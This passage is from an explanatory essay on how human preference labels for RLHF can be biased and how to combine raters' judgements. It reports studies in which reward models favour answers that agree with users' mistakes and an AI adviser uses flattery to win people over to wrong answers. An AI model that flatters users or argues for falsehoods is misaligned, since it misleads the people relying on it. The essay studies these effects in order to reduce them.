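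Whether more careful raters would solve the problem depends partly on whether reflection also strengthens partisan bias, as the motivated reflection account claims. If care in the 80/20 pool doubled and the partisan pull stayed the same, the share choosing the accurate answer would rise from 47% to 58%. If the pull doubled as well, the share would fall to 41%. In the experiments with time limits, longer thinking improved truth sensitivity and left partisan bias about the same, which supports the more hopeful result.

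### From agreement to sycophancy

When raters judge answers to their own questions, they can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. This can happen even if the pool of raters is politically balanced.

Suppose that half of the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each writes questions that reveal her opinions. She compares an answer that agrees with her and one that corrects her. The correction is better by 0.5, but she has a pull of 1 towards the answer that agrees, so she chooses that answer with probability σ(−0.5 + 1), or 62%. Raters from the other party do the same with their own questions, so the labels as a whole favour neither party. But the reward model scores each answer together with the question, so it can learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, whichever party the user supports.

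If the developer instead gave each question to a randomly chosen rater, half of the raters would share the user's opinion and half would not, so their biases would largely cancel out. The answer that agreed with the user would win only 40% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe this mechanism mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To find out whether a reward model will favour agreement with a false belief, they look only at pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, since other pairs don't compare the two. If raters favour agreement on average in these pairs, training will tend to make the model more sycophantic. Raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue, so collecting data from both sides doesn't prevent this.

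They suggest two reasons raters might lean this way. A rater may share the user's false belief, or may prefer an answer that seems supportive even if she disagrees with the user. Assigning raters at random would reduce the first problem but not the second. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but they don't test this.

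They tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistakes. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. When the researchers generated more answers to these prompts and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased. On the other prompts, where corrections scored higher on average, the same method reduced sycophancy.

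The labels lean toward agreeable answers less than this account might suggest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. The newest study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), covers three sets of human preference labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on outputs, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

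The remaining comparisons were ties. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Developers would want some of this agreement, because users are sometimes right. Chatbot Arena voters preferred more agreeable answers to valid factual claims by 14.2 points. But their preference for agreement was stronger, at 23.4 points, when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of claim, Community Alignment raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers (−2.3 points). The datasets differ in their users, prompts and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

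Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also point out that if many users in a dataset are right, raters will often have good reason to choose the answer that agrees with the user, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in itself. In this way, even careful, impartial raters could contribute to sycophancy.

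Sycophancy doesn't require human labels, either. Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, and the same researchers tested this with a small model. They chose values such as supportiveness and empathy that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. Criteria that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down.

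### Where the comparison with headlines is weak

Fact-checkers can usually establish whether a headline is true, but many AI outputs have no settled truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to include categories for claims that experts dispute, claims that rest on religion or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. Truth sensitivity has no meaning for such claims. If two raters prefer different answers about whether abortion is wrong, neither is necessarily mistaken, and a balanced pool of raters produces a compromise between their values rather than cancelling their errors.

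Raters also compare two texts, whereas participants in the headline experiments judge one claim at a time. A rater who is suspicious of everything will be equally suspicious of both outputs, so her general acceptance threshold shouldn't affect her choice. That threshold was the best predictor of false beliefs in the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, so people who misjudge headlines because of their threshold could still be good raters. Partisan bias also matters less if both outputs lean the same way.

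Signal detection theory can give a rough idea of what the headline results would imply for comparisons. Suppose raters had that study's average truth sensitivity (0.52) and partisan bias (0.66), and the bias made every congenial claim seem more believable by the same amount. If they chose between a true claim and a false one from opposite sides, they would pick the true claim 80% of the time when it was congenial and 46% of the time when it wasn't. In the longer Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to a kΔ of about 0.6 and a g of about ±0.8, so the invented values of 0.5 and ±1 are not extreme. But with the study-based values, about 88% of the pool would have to dislike the true claim before the preference reversed, compared with 72% in the invented example.

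Another difference is that raters usually follow written guidelines. Instructions to check facts or ignore their own opinions might make raters less careless and less partisan, but guidelines can also push all raters in the same direction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and thought the result made sense given how they had collected the data.

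Labels collected under different guidelines can also conflict when a developer combines them. Some HH-RLHF raters had to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to these labels and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model fitted only to harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of the prompts, and the model fitted to both kinds of label did so on 25%. The labels didn't record which instruction each rater had followed, so the reward model couldn't distinguish differences in instructions from differences in opinion. The same problem can occur unnoticed when raters interpret a single set of guidelines differently.

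## What studies of people judging model outputs show

None of the studies discussed here directly compares the two explanations. That would require giving raters the CRT, asking about their politics, and checking how well each predicts their mistakes in judging model outputs. Some of the studies measure how much people enjoy thinking and others measure their politics, and most use tasks that differ from a rater's job, so the evidence is indirect.

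### Accepting an answer without checking it

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people use a chatbot while working on an adapted version of the CRT. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly, at random. Participants could ignore the chatbot, but they consulted it on more than half of the problems. The three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

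In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the problems right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Faulty answers therefore reduced the number of problems people solved by about a third. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

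This is fairly direct evidence of too little reflection, because people can check an answer to a problem like Frederick's by doing the sum. Shaw and Nave call failing to check "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more, people with less need for cognition (how much someone enjoys hard thinking), and people with lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

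The link with intelligence complicates this result, as it does for the CRT, because some people who accepted a wrong answer may have tried to check it and failed. Shaw and Nave also tested paying people for correct answers and telling them after each problem whether they were right. This improved their answers overall, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar link with need for cognition when people discussed questions with an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with the adviser and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In each participant's first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every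 time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

Across the first three experiments, the adviser succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in people's need for cognition. After the researchers adjusted for the number of traits they had tested, that result narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but a similar result for changes in confidence was significant (p = .009). People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave better answers at first but were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think about an argument may protect people better than expertise. But only 3% of participants rated their expertise as advanced, so the study shows little about real experts.

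In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants looked for errors in plans and drafts written by an AI, a task closer to a rater's. People with higher scores for actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72), although Hubeny and colleagues had found that such people judged headlines better. Perhaps openness makes people readier to accept an AI's suggestions, or readier to doubt a draft that is fine. Either could lower accuracy, because the score counted both missed errors and false alarms.

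### What makes a wrong answer convincing

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants talked with another participant instead of the AI. Like the AI, these human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not they believed it. Everyone learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, the assigned answer was correct half the time.

The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people on that question. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these group percentages, treating the adviser's answer as a claim to accept or reject.

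| | True answer accepted | False answer accepted | Truth sensitivity (d′) | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human adviser | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

People were much more willing to accept whatever the AI argued for. They also seem to have been worse at telling its true claims from its false ones, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .27).

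The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' (a median of 237 characters, compared with 56), and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13%. This is consistent with the idea that raters who don't check an answer favour length and polish. But the AI may also have given better arguments, since the human advisers often knew little about the subject. Even when they had to defend a true answer, 35% of them said something false, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI did so in about 5% of such conversations.

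The content of the messages mattered as well as their source. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line stating the AI's answer instead of talking to it. After feedback showed that the AI was unreliable, talking to it still shifted people's confidence by 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for the single line.

To find which techniques were associated with success, Jones and colleagues had a language model label what happened in all 3,563 conversations. The model agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. Flattery was the best predictor of success. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the AI's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it disagreed with the AI.

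Flattery might work because people want to think well of themselves, which would be a motive in Kunda's sense, though not a political one. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. The newer model in the fourth experiment flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier model on the same questions, and it still won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation.

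Wording can mislead people even when the AI reaches the right conclusion. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 162 people who said they had medical training. For each question, taken from the American medical licensing exam, participants gave an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer. The researchers collected 939 responses.

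The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But averaged across the models, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong. When people had started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of cases where it was right.

The 5.6% is the more interesting figure, because these people can't have just copied the model's answer. One participant correctly answered a question about the cause of cervical cancer, but then read that the virus disrupts "normal cell cycle regulation". The phrase made another option look right, so the participant switched to it. Another abandoned a correct answer about a patient with earwax because the analysis mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. Both participants seem to have reacted to one striking detail without weighing it against the rest.

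Cheng and colleagues blame the models' rhetoric for such errors, but their experiment with people can't separate the effect of the models' wording from the effect of the information they gave. The hearing-loss remark, for instance, was alarming in tone but also raised a new consideration. The researchers later varied the wording while keeping the information the same, but only with language models standing in for the human decision-makers. The experiment with people also had no group that reconsidered its answers without an analysis, and some people change a right answer whenever they get a second chance.

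### When following the AI makes sense

When participants explained why they had changed their answers, the most common pattern was deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Cheng and colleagues call this authority bias and found it in 58.9% of the explanations they coded. However, trusting a source that is usually right is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-5.1 answered 86.7% of its exam questions correctly, far more than the participants did on their own.

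The same applies to the AI adviser. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final question was always one the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it changed people's minds.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
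| Participants didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who got no feedback followed an AI that had misled them four times in a row about as often as one that had been right every time. They evidently didn't notice the errors by thinking about its arguments, which fits the view that people misjudge information because they don't reflect on it enough.

But careful people might have followed the AI just as often. Suppose someone is 90% sure of her answer and believes the AI is right 90% of the time. When the AI disagrees with her, each answer has a 50% chance of being right by Bayes' rule, so she could reasonably choose either one. Prior beliefs about the AI could therefore explain why people so often follow it, just as prior beliefs about politicians could explain why partisans disagree about headlines.

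People given feedback followed the AI 67% of the time if it had been right, but only 21% if it had been wrong. Raters seldom get such feedback, so a rater who prefers a fluent but false answer usually doesn't learn of the mistake and keeps trusting fluent answers as much as before.

A rater's general trust in AI matters less when she compares two outputs, because both come from a model and she has to choose between them based on their differences. The findings most relevant to her are therefore those about flattery, length and striking details, which can favour one output over the other, but the evidence of cause and effect is weakest for these findings.

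### Political chatbots

None of the experiments above used questions that divide people by party. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people trust a chatbot less when its politics differ from their own.

The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model. One searched only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other had right-leaning sites and instructions. They didn't tell participants that the chatbots had political leanings, but listed some of each one's outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again.

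In the first study, 412 Americans used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two, and most liberals (88.8%) and conservatives (64.2%) chose the one that matched their politics. Preliminary research cited by He and colleagues shows a similar pattern on X, where Republicans seeking fact-checks tend to ask Grok rather than Perplexity, which the researchers consider more neutral.

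Once people were using a chatbot, its politics made little difference. The next table shows the average change in trust after the chatbot gave a verdict.

| | Both chatbots, in random order | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

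When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot was right. People were somewhat harder to convince that a false headline was true. Both chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, so people had good reason to follow them, and these figures don't show that anyone was careless.

In the first study, a like-minded chatbot raised trust in true headlines slightly more than an opposing one did. If we picked one change in trust from each group at random, the like-minded chatbot's would be larger only about 11 percentage points more often than the opposing chatbot's. For false headlines, whether people thought the chatbot shared their politics made no difference. For true headlines far from a participant's own politics, chatbots that seemed politically distant raised trust less than ones that seemed closer to the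 middle. This effect was clearer, but it appeared only in the first study.

The results count against a strong version of the partisan view, in which people reject whatever comes from the other side. They are weaker evidence about what happens when two answers disagree, because the two chatbots mostly gave the same, correct verdicts and differed mainly in tone and sources. The researchers also told both to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible. A rater who compares two answers about a tax cut, by contrast, may have to choose between different claims, only one of which suits her politics.

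People preferred a chatbot from their own side but accepted corrections from either side. If raters behave the same way, their labels will show more partisan bias when a developer asks which answer they prefer than when it asks which is more accurate. The study doesn't test this, because people chose a chatbot from a list of news outlets before reading any of its answers. Their choices also may not reflect loyalty, since a liberal who cared only about accuracy would make the same choice if she had found *The Guardian* reliable and Breitbart unreliable.

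### Why raters might prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and Bhattacharjee and colleagues both found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. This is still the clearest sign of self-serving judgement in preference data. Both studies analysed existing labels, so they show what raters chose but not why.

A rater who believes that rent control lowers rents might prefer an answer that agrees with her because she wants to be right. She might have read several articles that support her view and think the agreeing answer is more likely to be true. Or the answer might feel right at first glance, and she might never check it.

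Honest prior belief could have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally well written, and a rater chooses each one as often as she thinks it is correct. If she is 73% sure of her opinion, she will choose the answer that agrees with her 73% of the time. That is a pull of 1 in the longer Bradley–Terry formula, the same as in the earlier example of sycophancy. A rater with ordinary confidence in her opinion could therefore produce that much sycophancy without any wish to hear the opinion confirmed.

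The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people don't dislike disagreement in itself. The AI adviser always disagreed with participants on the final question, yet it persuaded most of them in the first two experiments, where they were unsure of their answers. From the pooled results, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade even 77% of people who were 90% sure of a wrong answer, compared with 83% of those who were only 50% sure.

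Few people have a stake in a physics puzzle, however. They may be less willing to give up a view about abortion or about a quarrel with a friend. That would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. People have more reason to want a particular answer on these subjects, as the motivational view requires. But raters also can't easily look up the answers, so they have to rely more on what they already think.

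Researchers could separate the explanations by adapting the headline experiments. If raters prefer outputs that agree with their views because they don't check for errors, giving them more time or making the errors easier to see should weaken the preference. Researchers could also separate motive from prior belief by randomly assigning raters to teams, as Hubeny and colleagues did, and having them compare outputs that favour one team or the other.

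### Labels without a settled opinion

These explanations all assume that a rater has some view of which answer is better, even if she reached it carelessly or for the wrong reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't reflect a view. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding from opinion polling that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion on the subject, but answered because somebody had asked.

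Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The PluriHarms ratings are less like preference labels because the raters judged users' prompts rather than model outputs.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's offer to help, in reply to a user's "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the cases and had made up a view on the spot in another 14. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

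An answer's quality can't change when its text stays the same, so these cases are good evidence that some scores are unreliable. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they also had to use judgement to sort the cases into types.

PluriHarms compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent. In 70.8% of comparisons, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

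Some of that disagreement may be reasonable. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second, possibly because maximising output sounds more like a power company's goal. For a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of people gave consistent ratings.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They counted people whose ratings varied relatively more within themes as less consistent.

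The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points lower than the other half's. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift in the mean rating when the inconsistent raters are left out. If the halves are the same size, leaving one out would shift the overall mean by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped this majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 prompts that flipped when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. So some labels change whichever half a developer drops, probably because raters were already closely divided on those prompts.

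The measure could also penalise raters who are good at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones. Suppose a theme contains three dangerous requests and two innocent ones. A rater who gives all five a score of 100 has no variation within the theme and looks perfectly consistent. A rater who gives the dangerous requests 90 and the innocent ones 10 varies a lot and may look inconsistent, although she distinguishes them better. This might partly explain why "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

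They also tested whether they could predict which raters would be inconsistent. Their PluriHarms model included political leaning, education, three psychological factors and several other characteristics of 97 raters, but none of these usefully predicted inconsistency. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing thinking style and politics together. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the psychological factors didn't include a CRT score, and the model predicted inconsistency rather than error, while a committed partisan could make the same error every time.

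Developers can use that difference to recognise labels that don't reflect an opinion. If raters see the same pair of outputs again some weeks later, those who favour a side or always prefer the longer answer will probably make the same choice, while those who had no view will often choose differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would cost an extra $250.

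## Choosing raters and combining their judgements

A developer who wants better preference labels can choose different raters, change how they work or combine their judgements differently. If raters think too little, the developer should pick people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), give them more time, ask for their reasons and show them sources. If raters favour their own side, it makes more sense to recruit equally from both sides, hide signs of who is speaking, or give extra weight to judgements that both sides share. If raters mainly know different things, they need to see the evidence the other side has seen.

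Some of this advice conflicts. Naming the news outlet helps careful readers judge a claim, but it also lets partisan readers see which side the claim comes from.

### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups of ordinary people could do the work of fact-checkers. The study used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's software had picked out, mostly because they looked misleading, concerned politics or health, or were spreading widely. Each of 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched every article.

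The professionals often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of .62. The researchers averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers from each party. Eight people who could see the publisher's name, or twelve who couldn't, agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with each other. With 22 people who saw the publisher's name, the correlation with the professionals' average was .66.

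This comparison makes the crowd look better than it is, because an average of three professionals is less noisy than one professional's ratings and so correlates more strongly with other ratings. If any two professionals correlate at .62, one of them should correlate at about .72 with the average of three others. So the crowd of 22 did almost as well as a single professional. That is still impressive, since each rating took about 36 seconds and ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

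The crowd did worse on articles that the professionals disagreed about. A crowd of 26 shown one true article and one that wasn't rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the professionals had been unanimous, but only 74–78% of the time if they hadn't.

A crowd of Democrats alone agreed with the professional fact-checkers about as well as a balanced crowd did, and better than a crowd of Republicans, so the study doesn't show that political balance made the crowd more accurate. But the fact-checkers may not be a neutral standard. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans called fact-checkers biased, and if fact-checkers do lean left, Democrats would agree with them more often without being more accurate. Part of the case for balance is therefore that it gives both sides a reason to accept the result.

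### Selecting raters by their CRT scores

People with above-average CRT scores agreed with the professionals more than other people did, in both parties. But a crowd of 26 high scorers did no better than a mixed crowd of 26 (p = .74). In a crowd that large, the low scorers' random mistakes mostly cancel out. When all the raters were high scorers, though, it took only about half as many to match the professionals' agreement with each other.

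If this carries over to preference labels, choosing raters by CRT score would let a developer collect fewer labels, but wouldn't much change what a reward model learns from a large number of them. But if careless raters share a mistake, such as preferring the longer answer, screening could improve the result even with many labels, provided that high scorers make the mistake less often. Allen's experiment can't show whether they do, because participants judged headlines, not pairs of answers.

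Screening by CRT score may also remove people with less schooling, whose preferences matter as much as anyone's, because the scores partly reflect skill with numbers and general ability. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the available raters, and 25% of its members pass the test, while 50% of everyone else does. The group's share of the panel falls to 11%. If its members need different things from a chatbot, like the low-income students in the college-admissions example, the reward model will learn even less about what they need.

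Excluding these raters is easier to defend when the question has a right answer. A low scorer may be worse at spotting a false statement about a tax cut, but she is the best judge of whether an explanation makes sense to her. A developer could use the test only to choose who rates factual accuracy and keep a broader panel for everything else.

### Time, reasons and sources

In the time-limit experiment by Sultan and colleagues, people without a limit had about 1.2 times the truth sensitivity of people with one. If raters make independent errors, averaging the impressions of n raters multiplies truth sensitivity by √n, so three raters with a time limit would do about as well as two without. Removing the limit is cheaper than hiring more raters, since people without one typically took only slightly longer. However, checking a long AI answer takes much longer than reading a headline. Extra time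 also left partisan bias unchanged.

There is less evidence on whether to ask raters for written reasons. Weighing competing interpretations helped numerate people in Ballarini and Sloman's very small study, but asking for reasons could backfire if people mainly use them to defend a choice they have already made.

Showing Allen's crowds the publisher slightly raised their overall correlation with the professionals, by .03 to .06, though the difference was statistically clear only in crowds of 24 or more. Allen and colleagues had thought that publishers' names might instead magnify partisan bias. They suggest that a name helps mainly when it conflicts with a reader's first impression, for example when an unlikely headline comes from a trusted newspaper. The title of *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* suggests that people also value sources when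 they judge corrections, although a correction that people find helpful isn't necessarily accurate.

Political cues are harder to hide in AI outputs than in news. A developer can remove a politician's name from a statement, but raters comparing two answers about abortion can tell from the content which way each one leans.

### When raters choose what to judge

Allen's participants couldn't pick their articles, but volunteers on Birdwatch, a fact-checking system that Twitter began testing in January 2021, could choose what to assess. They wrote short notes correcting posts or adding context, and rated whether each other's notes were helpful. In 2022, Jennifer Allen and others reported that these volunteers were more likely to challenge posts from the other political side and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes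 the same pattern in its review of research on the system, now called Community Notes.

The challenges may still have been correct. People may be good at finding real errors in posts they dislike, and if each side checks the other, more errors are found. But the result of a simple vote on a note then depends on who chooses to rate it, even if the system has equal numbers of users from both sides.

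### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter's answer was to separate a note's broad appeal from its appeal to one side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The baseline is how readily people in general call notes helpful, and leniency is how much more or less readily this rater does so. Only the third part, general helpfulness, determines whether the public sees the note. The last part is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

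The two notes in this table are invented, and the raters have average leniency.

| | Note that appeals to the left | Note that appeals to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| General helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Match with a left-leaning rater | +0.45 | 0 |
| Match with a right-leaning rater | −0.45 | 0 |
| Predicted rating, left-leaning rater | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rating, right-leaning rater | 0.00 | 0.75 |
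| Average from nine left-leaning raters and one right-leaning rater | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Shown to the public (general helpfulness of 0.40 or more) | No | Yes |

The first note would win a simple vote because most of its raters lean left. The second wins on general helpfulness.

Nobody tells the system who is left-wing or right-wing. It has only the ratings, and the program has to estimate everything else from them. In the 2022 version, it worked in five steps:

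1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. Find the values of all four parts that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. Large values incur a penalty, which is five times as heavy for the baseline, leniency and general helpfulness as for the viewpoints.
3. Give each note a provisional label: helpful at 0.40 or above, not helpful at −0.08 or below, and undecided in between.
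4. Remove people whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters.
5. Repeat the second step with the remaining ratings, and show the notes that reach 0.40.

The unequal penalty in the second step matters most. If mainly left-leaning raters like a note, the program can attribute their ratings either to the note's viewpoint or to its general helpfulness. Viewpoint carries the smaller penalty, so the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A note can earn a high score only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

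Leniency is like a low acceptance threshold in the headline experiments, and the match between viewpoints is like partisan bias. General helpfulness measures how much people like a note after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, not whether the note is true, so an error that both sides find convincing can still score well.

### Whether the method works

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on random samples of its users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw a note chosen by the old rule, which required 84% of raters to call a note helpful, were 22% less likely to agree than people who saw no note. Democrats rated the new method's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, and Republicans rated them about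 10 points more helpful.

The first figure is probably too high, because the team used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that performs best has usually benefited from some luck. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans.

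The effect of notes depended on the question people were asked. Notes made them less likely to agree with a post's main claim, but had no clear effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accepted that the claim was false but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. Raters asked whether an AI answer is "accurate" might interpret the word just as loosely.

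Requiring agreement between the sides can also delay notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a note cut reposts by about half when it appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% when it appeared after about 48 hours.

### Rewarding people for agreeing

In September 2022, the platform began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's final label. New contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes. The rule was meant to reward good judgement, but it also gave people a reason to guess how others would rate a note.

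Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed contributors' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and the match in viewpoints fell from .79 to .53. Contributors also wrote fewer notes on controversial topics relative to other topics.

The researchers conclude that people in the minority began to conform. But the link between viewpoint and ratings could also have weakened because contributors became less partisan. Elon Musk also bought Twitter in late October 2022, only weeks after the rule changed, so the site's users and the topics they discussed may have changed too. The study therefore gives developers good reason to worry about paying raters for agreement, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the harm.

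Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to consistent raters. They estimate the four parts and measure how far each person's ratings usually fall from the predicted ones. A rater's weight is one divided by the variance of these errors, so someone whose errors are typically half as large counts four times as much. A person who always disagrees with the majority can keep her influence if her viewpoint makes her disagreement predictable. This method predicted new ratings better than the platform's own. However, if many raters share a shortcut, its effect is counted as part of a note's general helpfulness, and the people who use it look consistent.

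### Separating preference labels in the same way

A developer could add viewpoints to the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing A = σ(quality of A − quality of B + rater's viewpoint × (viewpoint of A − viewpoint of B))

The baseline and the rater's leniency cancel out because they affect both answers equally. The developer would estimate quality and viewpoint together and train the language model only on quality.

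In the earlier tax-cut example, partisan raters chose the accurate answer 82% of the time if they liked it and 38% if they didn't. These rates are 1.5 and −0.5 on the formula's scale. Their midpoint, 0.5, is the true difference in quality and doesn't depend on how many raters each side has. Separating the labels by side would therefore correct for an unbalanced pool, provided the smaller side supplied enough labels for a good estimate.

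One practical obstacle is that few raters see the same pair of AI outputs, whereas a note on Birdwatch received ten ratings on average. A model would therefore have to infer an answer's viewpoint from its text. The developer would also need to record who gave each label. Raters would have to judge prompts written by people on the other side, so that the model could distinguish an answer's quality from its agreement with the user.

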